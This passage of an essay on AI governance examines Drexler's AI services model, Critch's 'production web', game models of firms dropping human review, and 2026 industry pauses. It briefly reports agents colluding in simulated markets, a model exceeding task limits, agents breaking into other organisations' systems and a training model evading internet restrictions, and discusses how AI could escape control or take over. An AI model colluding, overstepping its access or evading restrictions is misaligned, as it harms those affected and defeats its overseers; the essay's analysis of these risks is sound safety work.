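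A fine deters only an agent that cares about what it loses, so Pierucci and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the approach works whatever an agent's internal preferences are. A trading agent told to make money will avoid fines, but an agent with some other aim might readily pay them. Suspension works more generally because it removes the agent's ability to act.

The same team tested the idea in a simulated market in a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of language-model agents ran rival firms that sold several products. The firms chose quantities, and a product's price fell as its total supply rose. Earlier research had found that such agents learn to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product so that it has close to a monopoly. The researchers used six pairings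 of models, three with identical models and three with different ones, and ran 90 simulations under each set of conditions.

Half of the runs with no governance ended in severe collusion, compared with five out of 90 (5.6%) with the governance graph. The average level of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. In a third set of runs, the agents had a written "constitution" that prohibited collusion but carried no penalties, and this did not reliably reduce collusion. This fits the tests in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond the written limits on its task. The institution never rewrote an agent's decisions, so the improvement came from the penalties and from what the agents knew about them.

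These results are encouraging for a market in which two firms seek profit and everything relevant appears in public figures. They are weaker evidence about conduct that a monitor can't observe or that people can't define in advance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could score collusion by measuring how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's supply became. A regulator would find it harder to define a measure of misleading political advice.

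People also have to design the graph, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that this moves the alignment problem from the agents to the institution. If the only penalty is suspension, a small pricing anomaly may bring the same punishment as a cartel, while an aggressive agent may decide that breaking the rules is worth an occasional suspension. A graph with more steps can be fairer but is harder to understand and adjust. Pierucci and colleagues still argue that institutions scale better than inspecting the agents, since 100 agents form 4,950 pairs that might misbehave together, whereas people need to check the graph only once. But a new agent may have more to gain from cheating than the existing ones, so a penalty that deters them may not deter it, and people would then have to check the graph again.

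### Who directs AI work in 2026

Software engineers already supervise far more AI work than they could do themselves. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, reported that one engineer had supervised about 50 agent workflows to port its code. The workflows ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. Reading all of them would have required a pace of 81 lines a minute for ten hours a day, so one person can't have examined most of the code closely.

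A software port is relatively easy for people to direct, because the new version should behave as the old one did and an engineer can compare the two without understanding every line. This is close to what Drexler calls guidance, in which a person sets the objective and judges the result from outside the loop. New software often has no older version to compare it with, so its supervisor must first work out what counts as a good result.

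In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate depends on the models' judgement of how much AI systems had done.

OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said that "people still set our research priorities". More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed a person to intervene, so in Drexler's terms, OpenAI's staff were still participating in much of the research as well as guiding it. They may have intervened because an agent was stuck or because it was doing the wrong thing.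 More capable agents should get stuck less often, but if people check on them less as a result, they may also notice fewer of the agents' mistakes.

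## What happens when the owners of aligned services compete?

A firm may also check its AI systems less because its rivals check theirs less. Suppose two freight companies each have an AI system that plans routes, sets prices and hires subcontractors, and each system does exactly what its company wants. Managers at both companies review the plans every Monday. One company drops the review and wins customers by reacting faster, so the other drops it too. Now neither company has an advantage, and nobody at either one checks the plans. Both companies would prefer that they had both kept the review, but neither was willing to be the only one with a review.

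Even if every AI system serves its owner faithfully, the systems can together produce a result that no owner wants. Better task alignment doesn't obviously help, because neither system in this example did anything wrong.

### Drexler's case that leaders will keep control

In section 27, Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over quick tactical decisions to AI systems, such as when to launch a defensive missile or make a trade. But he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, because a strategy guides what an organisation does over months or years.

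Drexler suggests that when leaders ask AI systems for strategic options, the systems apply Pareto criteria and drop any option that another equals or beats on every count. The leaders then weigh the remaining costs, benefits and risks. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow for fast action. For example, planners revised American nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

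Drexler also expects leaders to want to keep their authority. Unless they are very confident that a system shares their preferences, handing over increasingly important decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits. He therefore predicts they will stay in control "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them.

This argument is convincing about a president deciding whether to let a machine choose the country's war aims, but less so about decisions that become strategic only when added together. Each price that a freight company charges is a tactical matter, but a year of prices may determine which towns it still serves. A reader discussing the blogger Peter McCluskey's review of Drexler's report brought up the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. Nobody had made a strategic decision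 to crash the market, but regulators concluded that automated traders working without human supervision had contributed to the crash. Other people credited the same traders with the quick recovery.

Section 32 covers openly hostile owners or AI agents. Drexler notes that many of today's defences rely on weapons that could also be used to attack, so one country's preparations alarm its neighbours. To avoid this, he proposes AI security services that are purely defensive. Their designers would test them in simulations that favour the attacker. In use, the services would watch untrusted parties closely enough to establish an upper limit on the physical harm each could do, and would step in if that limit rose too high.

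This plan requires powerful owners to agree on who runs the security services and whom they watch. Drexler sets aside "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people perceive and want, and he leaves open how the interests of powerful actors might align. Section 32 therefore describes what competing owners could build if they cooperated, but gives little reason to think they would cooperate.

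### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published several stories about how competition could go wrong. In one, companies adopt AI management assistants, which gradually replace the managers. The companies closest to full automation negotiate faster and close more deals. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

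The directors of these companies gradually lose track of whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need but the machines don't.

Critch blames the pressure to produce, which acts on companies whoever or whatever runs them. No system in the story seizes power. When readers asked how this could happen if the AI systems were aligned, he described an automated chief executive. At first, regular meetings with its board keep its decisions close to what the directors want. But the meetings are slow and rival boards are giving theirs up, so the directors tell the system to act without them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but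 it complies when they insist.

Each board in this story chose its own steps but wished the other boards hadn't made them necessary. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining. He mentions antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle to a deal.

### Would aligned systems warn their owners?

Paul Christiano replied that the systems in Critch's story are badly misaligned. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned system would work as hard to secure them as it does to supply its factories. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to its board where things were heading and ask for help in preventing it. Other companies would have aligned systems too, and their owners would have just as much to lose. In his view, a system that keeps its directors happy from day to day while moving further from what they really want is a central example of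 misalignment.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number very close to one as one is dangerous. He pointed out that multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero, while doing the same with one still gives one. People can keep small errors from compounding in this way by correcting them as they go, but in his story, competition has removed the meetings at which the directors would have done so.

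One reader suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work those meetings take. If a small team can correct the chief executive's course in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and competition caused most of the damage, as Critch says. If the correction takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, the system was never well aligned, which supports Christiano's view.

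Christiano also thought caring for people would cost too little to decide who wins. If most of the world saved 99% of its income and one group saved 95%, he estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The share would fall by only about 31% under the simplest assumption, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. A group could therefore spend generously on human welfare and remain influential for a very long time.

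Critch accepted that the long-run loss was small but worried about the early years. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group emerges that cares mainly about efficiency and makes its culture more productive, so the other culture copies it to keep up. The efficiency-minded groups on both sides then find it easier to make deals with each other than their host cultures do, because production is simpler to bargain over than human values.

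Christiano argued that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them. He saw no reason why production-minded firms would cooperate better than their countries, and he asked for a concrete example. Critch replied that highly automated firms could bargain faster and more creatively, but he didn't give the example Christiano wanted. The most speculative part of Critch's story, in which the automated side of the economy acts together, therefore has little support. The simpler claim, that boards drop their checks because other boards do, doesn't depend on it.

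Another reader questioned whether serving a company is the same as serving its owners. A shareholder may live beside a factory that raises the company's share price by polluting the local water. She may also own shares in a competitor that the company puts out of business. An automated chief executive told to maximise the share price would then have done its task while making her worse off.

### A game of review and delegation

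A small game can model part of the dispute. Two firms each choose between having people review their AI systems' decisions and delegating those decisions entirely. The table shows how much each firm values each outcome, with Firm A's number first.

| | Firm B reviews | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A reviews | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B reviews, Firm A gets 4 by delegating and only 3 by reviewing. If Firm B delegates, Firm A gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by reviewing. Delegating is better for Firm A whatever Firm B does, and the same is true for Firm B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both reviewed.

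These payoffs support Critch, because even a perfectly faithful adviser has to recommend delegation if it can't influence the other firm. A more intelligent adviser would recommend the same thing. The payoffs also support Christiano, because an aligned adviser can see that both firms prefer 3 to 2, and it would tell its owner so and propose a deal. But a promise isn't enough to secure the deal, because a firm that trusts its rival's promise can still gain 1 by breaking its own.

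Suppose a regulator fines any firm that delegates, lowering that firm's payoff by p. A firm now does better by reviewing if 3 > 4 − p when its rival reviews, and if 1 > 2 − p when its rival delegates. Both conditions hold when p > 1. Christiano can point out that a modest penalty turns the bad outcome into a good one, and Critch can point out that somebody has to create the penalty, which aligning each firm's AI system with its owner doesn't do.

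The firms might manage without a regulator if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each firm values the next quarter's payoff at 90% of this quarter's. Both agree to review, but if one discovers that the other has delegated, both delegate from then on. A firm that cheats gets 4 per quarter until its rival finds out, and 2 per quarter afterwards. Keeping the agreement is worth more if 0.9ⁿ is at least one half, where n is the number of quarters the rival takes to find out. The agreement therefore holds if the rival finds out within six quarters, but fails if it takes seven.

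Retaliation kept the price of lamps high in the same way, but a shop can see its rival's prices. A company would find it much harder to see whether people at a rival company still read what their AI systems propose. AI might help by giving firms better ways to inspect one another, and Christiano expects aligned systems to look for solutions of this kind. Critch thinks researchers need to work on such methods in advance.

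The number of owners matters too, particularly if the shared loss is catastrophic. Suppose both firms get −100 instead of 2 when both delegate. If Firm A expects Firm B to delegate, it would then rather review and get 1, so delegation is no longer always better. But if a hundred firms compete, and disaster follows once half of them delegate, one firm's restraint will almost never decide the outcome, so each firm again has a reason to delegate and hope that enough others don't.

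Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, argued that only a few owners would be decisive. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up about 40% of the world economy. Governments this powerful already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. He thought that if each government had an AI adviser that would not lie about an approaching catastrophe, they would force companies to slow down and would bargain with each other, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another.

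Shulman granted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, although he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom and cause human extinction this century at 10% or higher, and the chance that a single system would take over the world at about 3%. These are personal estimates, but they show how differently the two men judged the same incentives. Shulman's argument is strongest when the danger is obvious and imminent, and weaker when control is lost so gradually that no government ever faces a moment when it has to act.

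### Reasons to build an agent anyway

Owners may also want to abandon bounded services altogether. Drexler's defensive plan depends on a head start over dangerous agents, which he calls "unopposed preparation". In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked where that head start would come from. He argued that if an agent could take over the world before the defences were ready, many people would have a compelling reason to build one as soon as they could.

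Shah suspected Drexler would answer that such an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai replied that Drexler wouldn't then need a special defence against agents. Shah agreed that Drexler hadn't argued convincingly for a long gap between powerful services and powerful agents. But he thought agents with very long-term plans might be harder to build, because the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods.

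A first mover can have an advantage without an agent. In response to a talk by Drexler, another reader supposed that one country secretly develops much better hardware for running neural networks. Other countries could copy its software but couldn't run it, so they could no longer deter that country. The reader also imagined that every country's services might predict that whoever attacked first was certain to win. The advice to each country would then be accurate and faithful, and following it would lead to war. Drexler's proposals for defence work best if nobody gains a lead as large as the one in the first scenario.

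Military owners have their own reasons to remove people from decisions. In the discussion of Drexler's 2023 update, one reader thought that countries would need single "guardian" agents, because a group of services would take longer to observe an attack, decide and act. Another thought each side would have to automate at least as much as its opponent, until both had automated everything. A third replied that engineers can't vouch for a system that modifies itself, since the system in use is no longer the one they tested. A military would therefore accept such a system only if it was already losing. This is a good reason to expect armies to prefer fixed systems, but that preference wouldn't keep people in control, because a fixed, well-tested system can still have permission to fire without human approval.

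A participant in the discussion with Critch described how this could end in a war that nobody intended. Leaders on both sides overestimate their AI systems' military competence. The systems recommend, in good faith, commitments to retaliate automatically, and one incident triggers them all. The fighting then moves too fast for anyone to stop it, or the leaders decide that their machines are better able to finish it. Shulman thought that systems capable enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the risk and warn their owners. The participant replied that leaders might trust a system because it had done well in other fields, and that competition could leave them little time to test it on military tasks.

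The incentive to use an agent is simplest when the owner wants money. McCluskey expected human checks to delay a cancer cure by hours or perhaps months, and he couldn't think of a realistic case where such a delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent. One of his readers suggested high-speed share trading. A reader of Drexler's 2023 update argued that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but that an individual who just wants more money would still greatly value an agent that earns it without supervision.

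This exposes a gap in Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value. If an agent wins £1 million from other traders without making markets work any better, its owner has an excellent reason to run it even though the world gains nothing. The owner could instead ask a bounded service for a new trading plan every morning, but might lose to a rival whose agent changes its plan overnight.

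Drexler concedes much of this. In section 14.8 he writes of the "possibility (or likelihood)" that people will build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as money-maximisers, and says they pose "particularly difficult problems". In section 18.9, where he describes the system that profits by crashing a power grid, he adds that having ways to control a system does not prevent accidents or abuse. His only answer to private demand for such agents is the hope that security services will be strong enough to contain them.

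### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story depends on companies becoming so independent that they destroy the resources people need to survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that starts with ordinary economic and political changes. The paper applies "alignment" to societies as well as machines, calling an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

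People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, so businesses have to employ people and make things that people will buy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has done much to make governments responsive, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

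AI could remove the need for people in one role after another. Firms that insist on close human oversight would make slower decisions and lose to firms that don't. Employers would stop training people for work that machines would soon do, which would make replacing the remaining workers more attractive. A state that taxed AI companies' profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens' consent. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

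Such competition could leave people living comfortably on dividends or government payments but with less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even basic goods become unaffordable. Neither outcome requires AI systems to plan a takeover, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent either outcome.

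Christiano's question to Critch about where the profits go also applies here. If people own the companies and the companies' systems are aligned, the profits belong to people, who can spend them on food and land. Losing their jobs wouldn't by itself take away their power as owners. But this protects only those who own something, and only as long as the state enforces their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to change at the same time as the economy, so neither would reliably correct the other.

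Shulman's reply is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, which might look like prosperity for decades. He expected governments to act because their leaders would face imminent death. An aligned adviser could still warn a government about a distant loss, but the government would have to accept lower growth now to prevent it, and its rivals might not do the same.

The argument is more persuasive about the direction of the pressure than about whether it would overcome every attempt to resist it. While they still had power, voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but doing so in time would depend on the kind of coordination that Drexler mostly leaves to human institutions.

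### Pledges, pauses and an accord

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some evidence of how owners behave under this pressure. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it replaced that policy in February. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the game above, this amounts to reviewing only when a rival can't take advantage of the review. Anthropic's leaders made this decision themselves, so it supports Critch's claim that competition can weaken safeguards even when no AI system is at fault.

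OpenAI's conduct in August is evidence on the other side. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had no agreement that its rivals would stop too. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

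The game can account for this if accidents hurt the firm that causes them. Each firm gains 1 from delegating, so a firm that expects to lose more than 1 from an accident has reason to review even if its rival doesn't. OpenAI had reason to expect such losses after a break-in that brought investigations and bad publicity. Such restraint protects less against harms that fall mostly on other people or take years to appear. It can also be brief, as when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

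OpenAI paused work again later that month, after a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. The pause and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra show that a leading company will sometimes slow down after finding a serious fault in its own systems.

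In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

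Outside evaluators could help with hidden cheating, because an agreement is more stable when firms discover violations sooner. But the evaluators would have to be free to report what they saw, and there would have to be an agreement to check. Amodei's other two proposals need rivals to act together. Three days before his essay appeared, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation, which would make sense for a firm willing to accept a penalty as long as its competitors faced it too.

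The American government chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, a few days after saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In the terms of the game, the firms have exchanged promises and the legal penalty for breaking them is still zero, so any penalty has to come from bad publicity or the auditors' reports.

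Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the accord, initially with restricted access. Neither release broke a promise, because the accord covers controls and audits, and the companies had not agreed on a pace. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The United States and China had also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Shulman expected bargaining between major powers to begin with a recognised danger. These talks are a small step in that direction, but neither government has yet accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

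## Can a group of services become an agent that nobody designed?

Even if governments limited what their companies may build, limits on each system might not cover what the systems do together. A group of services could pursue an aim that no owner chose and that no single service has. Some people who discuss AI safety think this would happen almost automatically, because they assume that any set of capable, rational agents will in effect act as one. In section 6 of his report, Drexler calls the case for that assumption "extraordinarily weak".

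### Why rational parts need not make a rational whole

The idea gets its authority from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, the agent always maximises the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water.

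Drexler accepts the theorem but points out that its conditions are easy to satisfy. An agent that never acts satisfies them, as does one that values all outcomes equally. So does an agent that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could contradict the first. A superintelligent translator can therefore be perfectly rational in this sense and have no aim beyond translating the current sentence.

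The theorem is also about one agent's choices and doesn't apply to a group. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and that rational agents can leave one another worse off than necessary. The two firms that both gave up human review did this, ending with 2 each when they could have had 3. A single agent in charge of both firms would have chosen the better outcome.

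This failure to cooperate can be useful to a client. Engineers build it into the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images, another learns to spot them, and each improves because the other does. Drexler adds that if a service is a fixed function, it can't negotiate with another service or adapt its behaviour to suit the other.

His last objection is that modeling several agents as a single agent ignores a client's ability to put a question to one of them and then to its competitor. A house buyer, for example, can ask one service for a valuation and have a rival look for mistakes in it. This advantage lasts only as long as the services have no private channel between them, because if they can agree on a story first, the buyer may in effect be consulting a single agent.

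Drexler has good arguments that a group of rational systems need not behave as one agent. But under some conditions it will, and a small example shows what can determine whether it does.

### A timetable that three services choose together

Suppose a hospital uses separate scheduling services for its operating theatres, laboratories and wards. The services have to agree on one of three timetables for the coming week. Each service tries to save staff hours in its own department, and the table shows how many hours it would save under each timetable.

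| Service | Timetable A | Timetable B | Timetable C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatres | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratories | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Wards | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 6 |

The theatre service ranks the timetables A > B > C, the laboratory service B > C > A, and the ward service C > A > B. If they vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences are therefore inconsistent, even though each service's are consistent. A utility function for the group would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. If every change of timetable took an hour of office work, the group could vote to move from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and after three hours of work it would have the timetable it started with.

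The services can now give one another staff hours, provided that all three accept each deal. If the current choice is C, the theatres can offer the laboratories and the wards three hours each in return for switching to A. The theatres then end up with 3 hours instead of 0, the laboratories with 3 instead of 2, and the wards with 5 instead of 4. If the current choice is B, they can switch to A with the theatres giving the laboratories five hours and the wards giving the laboratories one. The theatres then end up with 4 hours instead of 3, the laboratories with 6 instead of 5, and the wards with 1 instead of 0. No deal leads away from A, because the other timetables save fewer hours in total, so at least one service would lose hours.

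The group now behaves as if it were maximising

U(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + v₃(x),

where the v's are the hours that timetable x saves in each department. Anyone who knows this sum can predict what the group will do. If someone proposed a fourth timetable that saved four hours in every department, the services would switch to it, because 12 is more than 11. Yet none of the services has the sum as its own goal, and no designer wrote it down.

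The change came from giving the services something to trade, a common measure of value, and deals that all of them keep. Without trading, the voting cycle returns. The deals must also require everyone's consent, because if any two services could impose a deal on the third, the services could keep redividing the eleven hours forever.

None of this makes the group's aim harmful. The hospital services want to save staff time, and they finish when they have chosen a timetable. Consistent choices make a group act like one agent, but the danger depends on what it is trying to achieve. But the sum leaves out everyone who isn't a party to the deals. If timetable A made patients wait a combined twenty extra hours, U would still be 11, and the services would still choose it. A group that kept cycling would be harder to predict but no safer for patients.

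### Drift without a will

Market economies make trades like these on an enormous scale, and Drexler agrees that an economy of AI services would show some of the tendencies people fear in an AGI agent. In section 19.7 he calls them *tropisms*, a word for the way plants grow towards light. He finds a tropism for each of Bostrom's intermediate goals:

- Most services avoid destroying themselves, as self-driving cars do, although missiles are an exception. Owners keep software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation.
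- Security services protect other software from tampering. They also let its owners upgrade or replace it, which an agent guarding its own goals would resist.
- AI systems become more intelligent, and technology improves, through a great many research projects that are each bounded.
- Services acquire resources by selling something of value, or else by theft and fraud.

In section 19.8, Drexler denies that these tendencies add up to a "superintelligent will". An ecosystem doesn't form plans, though it may be helpful to speak of it as having a will. He warns against defending the modest claim that an economy grows as if it wanted resources, and then treating it as proof that the economy will scheme to get them. He also thinks it circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue such goals, since only something that was already an agent could do so for that reason.

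When its route to a goal is blocked, an agent looks for another, unlike a plant growing towards a window when somebody closes the shutters. An economy falls somewhere in between. If a government bans one source of profit, nobody plans the economy's response, but thousands of firms each look for a new source. This kind of drift involves no overall plan to feign compliance until a better moment, so regulators can measure it and react. It can still lead to outcomes people don't want, such as the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

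### What Drexler concedes

In section 6.9, Drexler writes that people could combine services into a system that behaves like a unitary AGI agent. Such a system could also arise unintentionally, since evolution produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, including our own ancestors. He therefore regards unintended agent behaviour as "a real concern". But he expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, so researchers would have plenty of experience with them and would not suddenly face a powerful agent unprepared.

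In Section 11.7, Drexler similarly concedes that some systems built from stable, well-optimised components could behave in unexpected and troublesome ways. He expects developers to notice which designs cause trouble and avoid them, perhaps with AI tools that examine a design before anyone builds it. He thinks this is inherently easier than confining a self-modifying agent that might treat its developers as adversaries.

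In section 14.8 he recommends that engineers study how to make groups of services stable, reliable and transparent, and that other researchers use theories of agents to work out what a group looks like when it begins to act like an agent. He thinks both kinds of research are necessary because there is no sharp line between a system that merely reacts and one that pursues a goal.

His optimism therefore depends on small mishaps coming before large ones and on developers learning from the small ones. It also helps if somebody can see the whole design. A firm that assembles ten services can test the combination, but when services from hundreds of firms use one another through a market, nobody has chosen the combination or is responsible for testing it.

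### Why Ngo expected services to converge

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo argues that the pressure towards a single agent would be strong even if development started with services. He notes that the only general intelligence anyone has seen is that of humans, a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Evolution found it by a semi-random search, and Ngo thinks AI research works more like that than like principled design. Researchers might therefore get general intelligence by letting agents learn freely in simulated worlds, and using those agents as services wouldn't make them bounded.

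Readers of Ngo's essay questioned the comparison with evolution. One preferred to look at how earlier technologies had developed. Another argued that the outcome of a search depends on what it selects for. Evolution selected for reproduction, whereas AI researchers select programs that make money or impress other researchers, and such programs may well be services. Ngo replied that evolution was still the more relevant precedent because no earlier technology could do every human task in either form.

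Ngo also doubted that complex tasks divide cleanly. While writing his essay, he relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations and reading, and that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would form such an impression and pass it to another service that wrote essays. He didn't object to modules, but he expected those that training shapes freely to outcompete those whose roles people can specify or even understand. He pointed out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the usual ways.

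Ngo describes two ways that services, even if they come first, could turn into something like one goal-directed agent. In the first, a chief executive finds that she can't improve on the strategy one AI system gives her or on the way another carries it out. The company no longer needs her, so it joins the two systems and tells the result to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

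The second involves an overseer, a service that combines the others. Bounded modules are useful for a new job only if something selects and combines the right ones, which takes a broad understanding of the world. An overseer that allocates work on a large scale might need to run for as long as its plans take, so its training would no longer keep it focused on the short term. If it has goals of its own, it can use all the modules to pursue them.

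The most detailed reply came from a reader who expected people to keep making nearly all important decisions for a long time. The reader thought that checking an AI adviser's plan needn't take long. A driver following a navigation app, for example, can still notice that a road is closed. Ngo thought the human would resemble a board of directors, with the AI system as chief executive and the human ready to stop it. The reader answered that people have considerable control over chief executives compared with what they would have over a superintelligence with long-term goals. The overseer could itself consist of bounded services, and people could watch which services it used and limit what each one learned. They agreed that this depends on how well the work can be divided.

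Their other disagreement was about timing. Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system surpassed humans overall. An AI system might learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding the law as a lawyer does. But he expected services not to become comprehensive. They might never be able to do fundamental research, and separate work on agents might overtake them. Agents would have a more efficient internal structure and their own reasons to improve themselves, whereas services would improve only when people, who are cautious and slow, told them to. Drexler's model would then describe the early period well but fail to describe the most dangerous one.

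This affects what safety researchers should work on. On Ngo's figures, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points of risk, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes 4.5. Even if the risk from agents is harder to reduce, it may deserve more of the effort.

The same reader accepted that agents might improve themselves faster but, like Drexler, thought a long enough head start would let people build systems to control any new agent, as governments control most people today. Asked how likely that was, the reader suggested about 5% but called the number completely made up. Wei Dai raised the same worry here as under Shah's summary, that the services needed for safety would arrive after the risky ones. In response, Ngo withdrew his essay's conclusion, which had favoured research to make the services model more likely.

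The systems of 2026 don't fit Ngo's two periods neatly, because companies use the same general models both as bounded assistants and as agents that do research. That removes the period in which he expected limited services to dominate, but it also makes the overseer he describes easier to build, since a general model can already assign work to copies of itself.

### The same problems seen from the other side

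Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suspected that researchers who study a single dangerous agent and those who study an ecosystem of services are working on many of the same problems. He called this idea "box inversion" after circle inversion, a geometric operation that swaps the inside and outside of a circle. For a circle of radius R, a point at distance d from the centre moves to distance R²/d in the same direction. With a radius of 10, a point at distance 2 moves to distance 50.

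*Box inversion revisited* starts from the classic picture of a superintelligence in a box that might one day explode and harm the people outside it. The post then inverts the picture, putting people in the box and a growing AI ecosystem around them. Kulveit's earlier post, *Box inversion hypothesis*, gives examples of problems in one picture that he thinks correspond to problems in the other.

| Problem with a single agent | Problem with an ecosystem of services |
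|---|---|
| "Daemons", which are unintended optimisers that arise inside a system | "Molochs", which are competitive processes that produce results nobody wants |
| Ontologies, or how a system divides the world into concepts | Service catalogues, or how an ecosystem divides work into services |
| A system that manipulates its operator | Services that are addictive |
| A hard core of safety, including some ideas about how a system can remain open to correction | Stable defences and a layer of security services |

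If Kulveit is right, dividing an agent into services may only change the form of a safety problem. A company could avoid building a system that manipulates its operator but still sell a product people can't stop using. But pairing the problems doesn't show that they are equally hard. A government can tax or ban an addictive product, while an operator may have no defence against a far more intelligent manipulator. Kulveit accepted that the correspondence isn't exact. He published the first post unfinished, hoping someone else would describe the ideas more clearly.

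Jan Kulveit's research group works on the mathematics of systems made up of both people and AIs. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) interviewed him on subjects including hierarchical agency, in which agents are parts of larger agents. A theory of hierarchical agency could help with the research that Drexler asks for in section 14.8.

### Abilities and goals that only the group has

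A group can gain new abilities without gaining new goals, and the reverse is also possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses termites to explain the difference. A colony can build a mound, though no single termite can. Supposing that the colony is trying to build one predicts its behaviour very well, but supposing that a single termite wants a mound doesn't help to predict its movements. The test for a goal, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether ascribing one helps to predict behaviour. Ascribing a goal to the hospital services as a group does help once they can trade.

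New abilities can appear when combining parts removes the limits that made each one safe. In reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions without looking beyond its immediate score, while a *critic* never acts but estimates how much future reward a situation will lead to. If developers train the actor on the critic's estimates, the pair can plan far ahead. Suppose a robot has to walk past a small reward to reach a large one. The actor alone would stop at the small reward and the critic alone would do nothing, but together they would reach the large one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* applies this point to Drexler's services. Separate tools that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and make new compounds could together form a system that designs dangerous chemicals.

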